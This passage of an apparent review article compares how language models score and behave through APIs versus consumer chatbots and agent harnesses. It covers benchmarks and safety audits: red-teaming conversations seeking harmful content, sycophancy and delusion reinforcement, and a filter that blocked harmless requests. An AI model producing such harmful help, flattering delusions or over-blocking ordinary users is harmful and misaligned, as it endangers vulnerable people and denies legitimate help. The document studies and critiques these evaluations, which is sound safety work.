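| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 2.1 | 1.3 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

High API scores also make a gap in the API's favour easier to find. If a model scores 99% through the API, the chatbot can score at most one point higher but up to 99 points lower. The researchers chose near-ceiling benchmarks partly because they would expose such drops. But the ceiling can't fully explain the API's advantage, because all seven systems also scored higher through the API on AA-Omniscience, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%.

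The airline shouldn't subtract 3.4 points from a model's API score to predict how its refund assistant will perform, because the assistant uses the API with the airline's own added layers, not those of ChatGPT or Claude.

### Less consistent answers in the chatbot

Test–retest agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chatbots, so two runs disagreed on 3.1% of items through the API and 5.2% in the chatbots. Most of the difference came from ChatGPT. For the five Claude and Gemini systems, it averaged about one percentage point.

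Consistency and accuracy are partly linked. An application that gets 99% of answers right has few wrong answers that could change on a rerun, so when accuracy falls, agreement between runs usually falls too.

The largest drop in agreement, from 95.9% to 77.5%, was for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where accuracy also fell by 19 points. Half the rate of disagreement gives the within-item variance, which comes to 0.113 for the chatbot and 0.021 for the API. If each of the 133 questions varied independently, the gap would have a standard deviation from one run to the next of about

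$$\sqrt{\frac{0.113+0.021}{133}} = 3.2\text{ points}$$

But the paper's standard error over the five runs is 4.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. Something seems to have raised or lowered the scores of whole runs, not just individual answers. The researchers rotated the trials among accounts, so an account, a session or a server could be responsible. Their check for differences between accounts did not include this model.

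The WinoGrande test also took place on 8 March, three days after the date in the API snapshot's name, so it may reflect conditions soon after a launch. Based on the variation between runs, the 95% interval for the gap on these questions is about 5 to 33 points. The chatbot almost certainly did worse that day, but 19 points is a rough estimate. WinoGrande accounts for about two fifths of GPT 5.4 Thinking's average gap, which falls from 5.0 points to 3.3 without it.

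Shifts of whole runs also affect the count of 42 significant pairs, because the significance test assumes that answers within a run vary independently after accounting for question difficulty. GPT 5.3 Instant's 2.8-point gap on MMLU is significant under that assumption, with a standard error of 1.2, but not when the standard error is calculated from differences between runs, which gives 2.4.

### Why the rankings changed

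Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and again by chatbot score, to see whether the gap changes which model looks better. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Some of the reversals were between models from the same company. Claude Sonnet beat Claude Haiku on WinoGrande by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% in the chatbot. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ through the API but lower in ChatGPT.

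The average correlation of 0.52 combines 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores varied widely, with 0.07 on GSM8K, where all seven API scores lay between 97.9% and 99.1%. The GSM8K range corresponds to about three of the 237 questions, so rerunning the API test alone might have reordered the systems. The researchers don't report how well rankings from different API runs agreed, which could have helped separate variation between runs from the effect of the chatbot.

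The paper also compares the gap between API and chatbot scores with the difference between two model versions. The gap averaged 5.0 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking, while the API scores of GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 without reasoning differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring which model scored higher. The paper concludes that moving from the API to the chatbot can lower scores as much as downgrading by a full version. The sizes are comparable, but "downgrading" is misleading because the newer model, with reasoning off, scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

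### Attempts to reproduce the chatbot through the API

API tests would still be a good substitute for chatbot tests if a tester could make the API behave like the chatbot by changing its settings. Wang and colleagues first tried the system prompt, placing publicly circulated prompts for five of the systems before the benchmark questions. These prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the experiment tests only an approximation of what the chatbots use.

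Test–retest agreement for these five systems fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was close to the chatbots' agreement and not significantly different from it.

On average, the system prompt did little or nothing to bring the accuracy scores on individual benchmarks closer together. According to the paper's text, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 individual results in its appendix give smaller averages, 3.8 points before and 4.2 after.

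When positive and negative gaps are allowed to cancel out, however, the average gap in the same results shrinks from 3.4 points to about 0.5. The system prompt lowered the API's scores by about the right amount overall, but often on the wrong benchmarks. GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score dropped from 88.3% to 63.0%, far below the chatbot's 91.3%. GPT 5.4 Thinking's WinoGrande score hardly changed, ending at 92.6%, while the chatbot scored 75.0%. In some cases the prompt closed most of the gap. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's WinoGrande score from 97.0% to 92.2%, almost the same as the chatbot's 92.0%, and GPT 5.4 Thinking's score on the sycophancy test from 84.8% to 73.4%, close to the chatbot's 75.6%. A tester who looked only at the overall average would wrongly conclude that the system prompt explained almost all of the difference between the API and the chatbot.

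The researchers then varied the sampling and reasoning settings for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, with three runs per setting. Changing the temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the eight model–benchmark combinations. Changing the reasoning budget had a significant effect in only one combination, raising GPT 5.4's HellaSwag score from 92.1% at the low setting to 94.4% at the high one. Claude Sonnet's HellaSwag score varied more, by 4.2 points, but three runs were too few to distinguish this from chance.

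These experiments leave the largest gaps unexplained. The researchers had no public system prompt for Claude Haiku, so they could not test whether one caused its 28-point gap in sycophancy. They varied sampling and reasoning settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps for these models averaged 2.4 points.

The reasoning test covered settings from low to high but not "off", which makes a much bigger difference. In the comparison of model versions, GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% on WinoGrande without reasoning, nearly nine points lower than with it. If ChatGPT skipped reasoning on some questions, that could explain part of the 19-point gap. It could not easily explain all of it, because the chatbot's 75.0% was lower than GPT 5.4's score without any reasoning.

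### Whether both routes lead to the same model

A simpler explanation for some of the gaps is that the chatbot and the API used different models. Wang and colleagues treat this as a central limitation, because providers don't generally reveal which snapshot produced a chatbot's response. Matching names are weak evidence that the models are the same. For example, the API name for GPT 5.3 Instant was gpt-5.3-chat-latest, which is an alias and not a dated snapshot.

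Sending the requests to the API and the chatbot at the same time rules out an update to both between the two tests. There could still be a lasting difference between them, such as different model weights. An engineer who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause, but it may not matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a published API score, since the chatbot performed differently either way.

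### Results with web search on

Wang and colleagues tried to switch off web search, but many people use chatbots with it on. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant both with and without search. They sent 198 BBQ questions and 203 questions from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, through the API and through ChatGPT without logging in. They ran each question three times in each condition, all within one week.

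| Benchmark | Search | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered every score, but it lowered the API's SafetyBench score so much that the chatbot then scored higher. A comparison made with tools off may therefore rank the API and the chatbot in the wrong order for people who use the product with tools on.

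Even with search off, the two experiments produced opposite results on BBQ. Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in the chatbot than through the API, while Encarnación and colleagues found that it scored 2.8 points lower. One team used Enterprise accounts and the other used no account. The teams also used different questions. Encarnación and colleagues took 18 from each of BBQ's 11 categories, while about half the questions in Wang and colleagues' random sample combined race with gender or with social class. Chance may also have contributed, since the 2.8-point gap fell just short of statistical significance.

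Encarnación and colleagues also used repeat runs as a baseline. On BBQ without search, two API runs gave different answers to 8.9% of questions, and two chatbot runs to 10.0%. An API run and a chatbot run differed on 13.0%. Switching between the API and the chatbot therefore added about three percentage points, and most of the disagreement would have occurred without it.

Cited sources also vary between runs of the same system, so much of the difference between the API's and the chatbot's sources is probably ordinary variation between searches. Encarnación and colleagues found that, with search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's and the chatbot's answers. But in *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that even two answers obtained through the same route had only 17% to 18% of their cited pages in common, compared with 11%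 between the API and the chatbot. The two experiments' figures aren't directly comparable, because Encarnación and colleagues pooled the pages from three runs.

### Gaps that reverse between versions

Pu and colleagues sent 50 patients' questions three times each to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, through both ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's and asked the patient for more information more often (in 76% of runs, compared with 54%). With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's answers were harder to read and asked for more information less often (52%, compared with 77%). The new weights may not be the only cause of the reversal, because only GPT-5.4 ran with web search and extended reasoning.

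The medical content differed less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. For GPT-5.3, these lists overlapped by an average of 65% when both answers came from the API or both came from ChatGPT, and by 62% when one came from each. The API is therefore a closer substitute for the chatbot when testing which conditions the answers mention, but testing tone or layout would require the chatbot itself.

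Experiments on other behaviour have found reversals too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o showed more harmful behaviour through the API than in the chatbot, while GPT-5 showed slightly more in the chatbot.

A gap between the API and the website can also appear while the model's name stays the same. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) repeatedly asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave an average rating of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the website. In February 2026, the API average was 75.0, but the website average was 5.5. Thirteen of the 15 website runs returned zero, and the other two returned 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues interpret the bare zeros as a breakdown rather than a considered judgement.

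The experiment used one claim and a few website runs, so it can't show how often such changes happen. It does show that a close match between API and chatbot can disappear within three months. Any gap between the two, including the 3.4 points from spring 2026, should therefore be reported with its date.

### Personality questionnaires

In another comparison, chatbots gave more hostile answers to personality questionnaires than models did through the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) used 11 Russian-language questionnaires on personality, mood and aggression. The researchers ran 22 models through APIs, repeating each questionnaire three times at each available temperature. Fifteen volunteers also pasted the questionnaires into the chatbots they normally used, starting a new chat for each questionnaire. The researchers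 then compared the two sets of answers for seven models.

Scores for aggression and hostility were lower through the API than in the chat products, although the paper shows the sizes of the differences only in charts. Fedorinina and colleagues found this surprising because they would have expected stronger safety restrictions in the chat products. The result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that most chatbots were more sycophantic than their APIs, because a model can side too readily with people who describe a dispute and still choose hostile answers when prompted to fill in a questionnaire as a human.

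The design cannot show that the interface caused the difference. The API models were told to give "the first answer that comes to your mind", while the chatbots were told to give an accurate answer that matched the model's state. Some volunteers used GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-Max, which are not on the paper's list of API models. All the volunteers had used their chatbots, which had memory functions, for more than six months. Wang and colleagues switched memory off to exclude this kind of influence.

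Fedorinina and colleagues studied whether chatbots come to resemble their users, so memory was part of what they were testing. Each volunteer filled in the same questionnaires as their chatbot, and the correlations between their scores across 40 scales ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. But such correlations can arise without any adaptation. If most people and most chatbots score low on depression and high on openness, any person's profile will resemble any chatbot's. A better test would be whether each chatbot resembled its own user more than it resembled the other 14 users. Repeating the questionnaires in new accounts, with the same model and prompt, would separate the effect of memory from that of the chat interface.

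## Experiments that compare safety behaviour in an API and a chatbot

Comparisons of safety behaviour in an API and a chatbot depend heavily on the graders. Most benchmark questions have an answer key, so software can grade them, but safety tests usually need a person or an LLM judge to decide whether a reply encourages a delusion, holds back information or gives dangerous help. Some experiments found the API safer and others found the chatbot safer, and several ran different models in the two.

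### Long conversations about delusions and conspiracies

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They took 14 opening messages from an earlier benchmark, most written in the voice of users who showed signs of mania or believed in a conspiracy. They tested each message on both models, through both the API and ChatGPT. Another model, Kimi K2, simulated a trusting user for 20 turns. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

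Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and a reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

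| System | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 1.7 times as high through the API as in ChatGPT. The difference is 5.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 9.2 if the conversations are independent. GPT-5 scored 0.3 points higher in ChatGPT, but this difference could easily be chance, since its interval runs from −1.2 to 1.8.

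The paper's text and its project page differ on one result. In the text, GPT-4o's API replies showed about one-eighth as much helpful behaviour as GPT-5's replies in ChatGPT, while the project page compares the API replies with GPT-4o's replies in ChatGPT. The scores support the project page. GPT-4o scored 0.29 through the API and 2.39 in ChatGPT, which is about eight times as high, while GPT-5 scored 3.22 in ChatGPT, about eleven times as high.

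The paper also reports that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, based on scores of 0.81 and 0.02. Because the API score is so close to zero, rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 32 to 54.

From the start, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more through the API than in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT caught up, and after turn 15 the two were about equal. A five-turn test would have shown a bigger difference than the 20-turn test did.

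The two assistants often disagreed about individual replies. Their scores for each behaviour correlated at 0.41, rising to 0.52 when the behaviours were combined into harmful and helpful totals. Agreement was highest for suggestions of outside help (0.68) and almost absent for harmful advice (0.09). Each system's average covers 280 replies, so much of the random disagreement cancels out. The main pattern was also the same in each assistant's scores and in GPT-5's. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the figures for harmful advice.

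### Which model answered in ChatGPT

Kirgis and colleagues assumed that the API and ChatGPT used the same underlying models. They reached the API through OpenRouter, a broker that forwards requests to model providers, so the broker's settings could explain some of the difference. A change inside ChatGPT is a more serious problem for the GPT-4o comparison.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the router could send individual messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. The researchers ran their API tests in early October. If the ChatGPT conversations took place around the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies that the researchers attributed to GPT-4o.

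A rough calculation shows how much routing would be needed to explain the gap. Suppose a share *f* of those replies came from GPT-5 and had its average harmful score in ChatGPT, while the rest matched GPT-4o's score through the API. Then

$$12.70\,(1-f)+2.26f = 7.40$$

which gives *f* = 51%. The same calculation for helpful behaviour gives 72%. Routing would therefore have to affect more than half the replies to explain everything, though less routing could explain part of the gap.

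Some details fit this explanation. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's helpful behaviour outweighed its harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. A router triggered by emotional distress might produce that pattern. One assistant noted that a GPT-4o conversation in ChatGPT "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". But hidden instructions about users in distress could have had the same effect. According to Turley, ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, so a tester could have checked, though this would have added a question to the conversation.

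### The same API name two months apart

The opening messages and much of the method came from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark that Sam Paech, one of the paper's authors, had run through the API in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared those results with their own on the same 14 openings, using GPT-5's grades for both. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful in August, but more helpful behaviour than harmful in October, under the same API name. The human graders, who assessed only the October conversations, found 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful.

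GPT-4o's API results were about the same in both months. A change in the simulated user, the judge or the broker would probably have affected GPT-4o too, so the most likely cause is a change to GPT-5 itself.

The API name was gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company had taught the model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and point people towards professional care. The graders were scoring similar behaviours, so the update could well explain the reversal.

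OpenAI published both documents on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update. Until then, anyone who relied on the August results would have been wrong about the model behind that name. The update also makes it harder to compare GPT-5 in the API with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, because conversations before and after 3 October may have used different weights.

### Caution in answers to sensitive statements

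In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how cautiously Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 answer through the API and through the website. They sent each model 100 statements and questions on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive topics, once by each route, within one week of October 2025. Two LLM judges and two human annotators then decided which answer in each pair was more "moderated", meaning more restricted, censored or cautious. They could also judge that the two were equal or that neither was moderated.

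| Assessor | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-4o judged the website's answer more moderated than the API's in 18% of pairs for both Gemini and ChatGPT. It judged the API's answer more moderated in 9% of the Gemini pairs and 13% of the ChatGPT pairs, and found no difference in 73 of the Gemini pairs and 69 of the ChatGPT pairs. The paper's abstract describes these percentages instead as how often the website and API answers were moderated.

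All three assessors found more moderation on the websites, but only Claude's results are too uneven to be chance. The other two assessors' results split 18 to 9 and 18 to 13. If the website and the API were equally likely to be the more moderated one, splits at least that uneven would occur 12% and 47% of the time, respectively.

The assessors also disagreed about which pairs differed. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

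$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on 49% of the Gemini pairs. Chance alone would have produced 38%, given how often each of them chose each verdict, so kappa is 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the ChatGPT pairs, Claude and the annotators agreed only 14% of the time, for a kappa of 0.04. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, who made their decisions together, so the experiment can't show how well people working separately would agree.

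Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of moderation. The LLM judges were told to count both missing detail and added warnings as moderation. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API. A longer answer can contain both more information and more warnings, so one assessor might call it more moderated while another considers it more complete.

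Lipphardt and colleagues also used a trained classifier that labelled each answer separately. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. For Gemini the pattern was reversed, with 78% on the website and 89% through the API. The paper averages the two products, giving 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs, which obscures their opposite results.

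With only one answer per condition, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the website from ordinary variation between runs. Refusals in particular can be inconsistent. In their BBQ tests, Encarnación and colleagues got six refusals in 2,376 answers. These involved four questions, and the model didn't refuse any of them on all three runs in the same condition.

The API and website requests also differed in where they put the sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements". It was a system prompt in the API requests but part of the user's message on the websites, and models can treat instructions differently depending on where they appear. The researchers could have avoided this difference by putting the sentence in the user's message both times. The websites may also have had their own system prompts, which the researchers couldn't remove.

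A set of harmless questions would also have helped. If the websites added just as many warnings to answers about gardening, the difference would be in general style and have little to do with sensitive topics.

APIs also have safety filters. The researchers had planned to use Gemini as a third judge, but its API blocked all their requests to compare moderation and returned safety as the reason.

### Conversations that sought harmful content

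Steel and colleagues, at McGill University in Canada, measured how often four products could be led to produce harmful content. Their 420 conversations in May and June 2026 covered six types of harm named in a proposed Canadian law, including self-harm, cyberbullying, hatred and terrorism. A simulated user repeatedly tried to get the harmful content, in English or French, and an LLM judge scored the replies. Each system had 60 valid conversations.

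| Product | Harmful content, API | Harmful content, app | Model in the API | Model in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | – | Not disclosed |

The ChatGPT app produced harmful content in 23 conversations, compared with 37 through the API. If the conversations were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 41 percentage points. The actual uncertainty is harder to calculate because the conversations covered only ten goals, each repeated in two languages.

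The app mostly served a smaller model, so this gap doesn't show that the app's safety filters worked. The smaller model may have refused more often, and it may also have been worse at giving harmful help. The judge scored how convincing and specific each answer was, so a vague answer could fall below the threshold for success even if the model had not refused.

The ChatGPT app had 14 fewer failures than the API, and four of the six harm categories account for 12 of that difference. Cyberbullying accounts for the other two, with the app failing in four of six conversations and the API in all six. When the simulated user wanted help making fake intimate images of a real person, both the app and the API gave it in all six conversations.

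Gemini failed 40 times in the app and 37 times through the API. Claude failed four times in the app and once through the API. Both differences could be due to chance. The Claude comparison is the most informative about the effect of the app, because the app and the API used a model with the same name, but with so few failures it can only rule out a large effect.

Meta AI's low rate of harmful answers came largely from a filter that stopped 87% of its conversations. The filter often stopped them at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The auditors counted only harmful answers and didn't measure how often any of the products refused ordinary requests, so these mistaken blocks made Meta AI look safer.

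Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so the auditors could compare two models through the same API. The overall failure rate changed little, from 58% to 62%. But failures on self-harm fell from ten of 12 conversations to four, and failures on cyberbullying rose from one of six to all six. Replacing the model can therefore cause changes as large as ChatGPT's gap, at least within a category.

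Repeated conversations often ended differently. The audit covered 140 combinations of product, route, language and goal, with about three conversations for each. In 27% of the combinations, at least one conversation produced harmful content and at least one did not. Some of that variation came from the simulated user, whose messages changed between conversations. If a company tested each goal only once, its product could pass by luck.

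The auditors also accessed the API through OpenRouter and discarded about 42% of the conversations they attempted, mainly because of faults in the simulated user's messages. The results describe determined users, so they don't show how often these products harm people in ordinary use.

### Advice to someone who may be injured

Safety involves more than refusing dangerous requests. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone asks for support. They wrote a message of about 120 words as if from a distressed person hurt in a fight. They collected 30 responses from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok in each of three conditions: a spoken message through the API, a spoken message in the app and a typed message in the app.

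All four models advised medical care in every API response and every typed conversation in the apps. In the apps' voice mode, Claude and Gemini each did so in 25 of 30 conversations, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. But none of the 120 API responses asked whether the user was safe or checked how badly they were hurt. In the apps, Claude did this in 22 of 30 spoken conversations and 23 of 30 typed ones, while Grok did it in four spoken conversations and no typed ones.

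The shorter length of spoken answers can't fully explain why some left out the medical advice. GPT's median answer was 113 words in voice mode and 118 in text, yet nine of its spoken answers left the advice out.

Here too, most of the API and app models differed. For example, the API test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the app ran Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 answered in both places, but its API couldn't accept audio, so the API version received a transcript and measurements of the voice instead. All the results come from a single message, and other situations might produce a different pattern.

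### Why neither side is always safer

The directions of the gaps vary by product and by behaviour.

| Behaviour | System | Better result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling delusions | GPT-4o | Chatbot | GPT-5 may have written some replies |
| Handling delusions | GPT-5 | API | Small enough to be chance |
| Withholding harmful content | ChatGPT | Chatbot | Different models |
| Withholding harmful content | Gemini, Claude | API | Small enough to be chance |
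| Asking whether the user is safe | Claude Sonnet 5 | Chatbot | Different form of input |
| Advising medical care | Grok | API, compared with voice mode | Different models |

The table omits *Dual Standards* because a more moderated answer isn't necessarily a safer one. For example, refusing to answer one of the paper's questions, "What happened in Tiananmen Square?", would not protect anyone.

Neither the product nor the API is safer as a general rule. Grok's voice mode omitted medical advice in two thirds of its answers, while the API never omitted it, and Fedorinina and colleagues found lower hostility through the API. However, ChatGPT's app produced less harmful content than its API, and Claude asked about the user's safety only in the app. These results compare the systems as people use them, so they are evidence against a general rule even where the cause of the difference is unknown.

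A chatbot can be safer than its API in some ways and less safe in others, because its layers have different purposes. A filter removes some harmful answers, which can make the chatbot better at refusing dangerous requests. But instructions to be brief may remove warnings, and instructions to be friendly may encourage flattery and make the chatbot worse at disagreeing with the user.

A business that builds on an API can't assume that its application will behave like the provider's chatbot. For example, if a passenger tells an airline's assistant about an injury, the assistant may not ask the follow-up questions that the same model asks in the provider's chatbot. The airline would have to test for this and perhaps add an instruction to ask them.

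### Separating a filter from a change of model

When the app and the API run different models, the missing test is usually the app's model through the API. Let *h*(*m*, *s*) be the number of conversations in which model *m* produces harmful content in system *s*. If the API runs model *A* and the app runs model *B*, then

$$h(A,\text{API})-h(B,\text{app}) = \bigl[h(A,\text{API})-h(B,\text{API})\bigr]+\bigl[h(B,\text{API})-h(B,\text{app})\bigr]$$

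The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of everything the app adds. For ChatGPT, the two effects add up to 37 − 23 = 14 conversations. If the app's mixture of models had failed in 35 of 60 conversations through the API, the change of model would account for two of the 14 and the app's other layers for 12. If it had failed in 25, the change of model would account for 12 and the other layers for two.

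A provider can also run model *A* inside the app. If the filter works better on one model's answers than on the other's, the split depends on which model the tester uses to measure it. The tester needs all four combinations to see this.

Outsiders may not have API access to the app's exact model, but they can record which model answers each message. The auditors had this record for Gemini, whose app used 3.5 Flash for 60% of its traffic. Comparing only the app conversations that used 3.5 Flash with the API conversations would remove the known difference in models, although the app might have used 3.5 Flash for particular users or times of day.

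Even when an API and a chatbot use the same model, system prompts, memory and tools can make them behave differently, as can filters. To isolate a filter's effect, a provider can save the model's answers and compare what users would see with the filter on and off. It also needs to save incoming messages, since some filters block a request before the model answers. The provider can run the model privately on those blocked requests to see whether its answers would have been harmful. An outsider can count visible blocks, as auditors have done, but can't tell how many of them prevented harm.

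In long conversations, early differences also change what the simulated user writes, so by the tenth turn the API and the app may be responding to quite different messages. Testers can reduce this by saving the user's side of some conversations and replaying it in both systems several times on the same day. A fixed script won't always fit the replies, so it should only supplement free conversations.

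A filter also needs testing on harmless requests about the same subjects. A filter that blocks 87% of conversations seeking harmful content and 2% of similar harmless ones distinguishes between them well. If it blocks 87% of both, it protects users only by blocking the whole subject, and it will also turn away people who need help with self-harm or bullying.

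## Experiments that keep the model and change the software around it

An API and a chatbot can differ in many layers at once, and outsiders often can't tell whether both use the same model. Researchers who run the surrounding software themselves avoid both problems. They put one model into several harnesses, give each the same tasks and compare the scores.

The results of these experiments conflict on how much the harness matters. In some, changing the harness moved scores more than changing the model did. In one that used reruns as a control, switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the old one. Most of the large effects are specific to particular pairings of model and harness, and several can be traced to a cause, such as the model calling a tool that the harness doesn't have.

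### Crossing models with harnesses

In a crossed design, every model runs in every harness, and every combination runs several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of one run as

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

$\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is model *m*'s average minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is harness *h*'s average minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the part of a model-harness pair's average that $\mu$ and these two effects don't account for. It is positive when the model and harness score higher together than expected from their separate averages. Rerun variation, $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$, is the score of run $\sigma$ minus the average for its pair.

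Suppose the airline tries two models in two harnesses and runs each pair twice.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70%, 74% | 60%, 64% | 67% |
| Model B | 50%, 54% | 56%, 60% | 55% |
| Average | 62% | 60% | 61% |

Model A is 6 points above the overall average of 61%, and model B is 6 below. Harness X is 1 point above the average, and Y is 1 below. Adding the effects of model A and harness X to the overall average gives 61 + 6 + 1 = 68%, but that pair averaged 72%, so its interaction is +4 points. The other three interactions are also 4 points in size, and every run is 2 points from its pair's average.

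To compare the four sources of variation, the tester squares each effect and adds up the squares over the eight runs. The model contributes 8 × 6² = 288, the harness 8 × 1² = 8, the interaction 8 × 4² = 128 and reruns 8 × 2² = 32, for a total of 456. The model accounts for 63% of the variation, the harness for 2%, the interaction for 28% and reruns for 7%. If the airline looked only at the harness averages, it would choose X, which is right for model A but lowers model B's score by six points.

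Each pair's average comes from only two runs, so the other three figures include some rerun noise. Dividing the reruns' figure of 32 by 4 (eight runs minus four pairs) gives 8, the average amount that noise alone would add to the harness figure. Harness X's small lead may therefore be noise, but the interaction is 16 times as large as noise would typically produce. With only one run per pair, the tester could not separate the interaction from rerun variation.

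The *MedicalHarness* experiment ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The tasks were clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, data work such as matching patients to trials, and hospital administration in a web browser. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and reruns for 18%. By the method above, noise alone would produce nearly 6 of the interaction's 12 percentage points.

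The shares depended on the task. On patient histories, the harness and the interaction together reached 40%. On data work, where agents rarely succeeded, reruns accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

Harnesses often differed in whether the agent answered at all. On calculations and patient histories, answer rates for the same model differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one Qwen model, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. Such timeouts need a quite different fix from wrong answers caused by the harness.

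### The case that the harness matters more than the model

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that when models of similar ability do long tasks, the harness often affects scores more than the model does. In the public leaderboard results they collect, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standard harness. On another coding test, GPT-5 scored 46% in one harness and 12% in a more general one.

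Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the scores can't show which parts made the difference. They therefore ran a crossed experiment, testing every pairing of three models and three harnesses twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries and no way to shorten a long history, while the fullest one checked each step and could roll back mistakes. Moving from the minimal harness to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5. Within any one harness, the models differed by at most 5 points. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

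The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard and designed three harnesses to differ widely. Adding a weak model would have lowered the ratio. They don't claim that 7.8 is universal, and they limit their thesis to models of similar ability. They also count six of nine possible reversals in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

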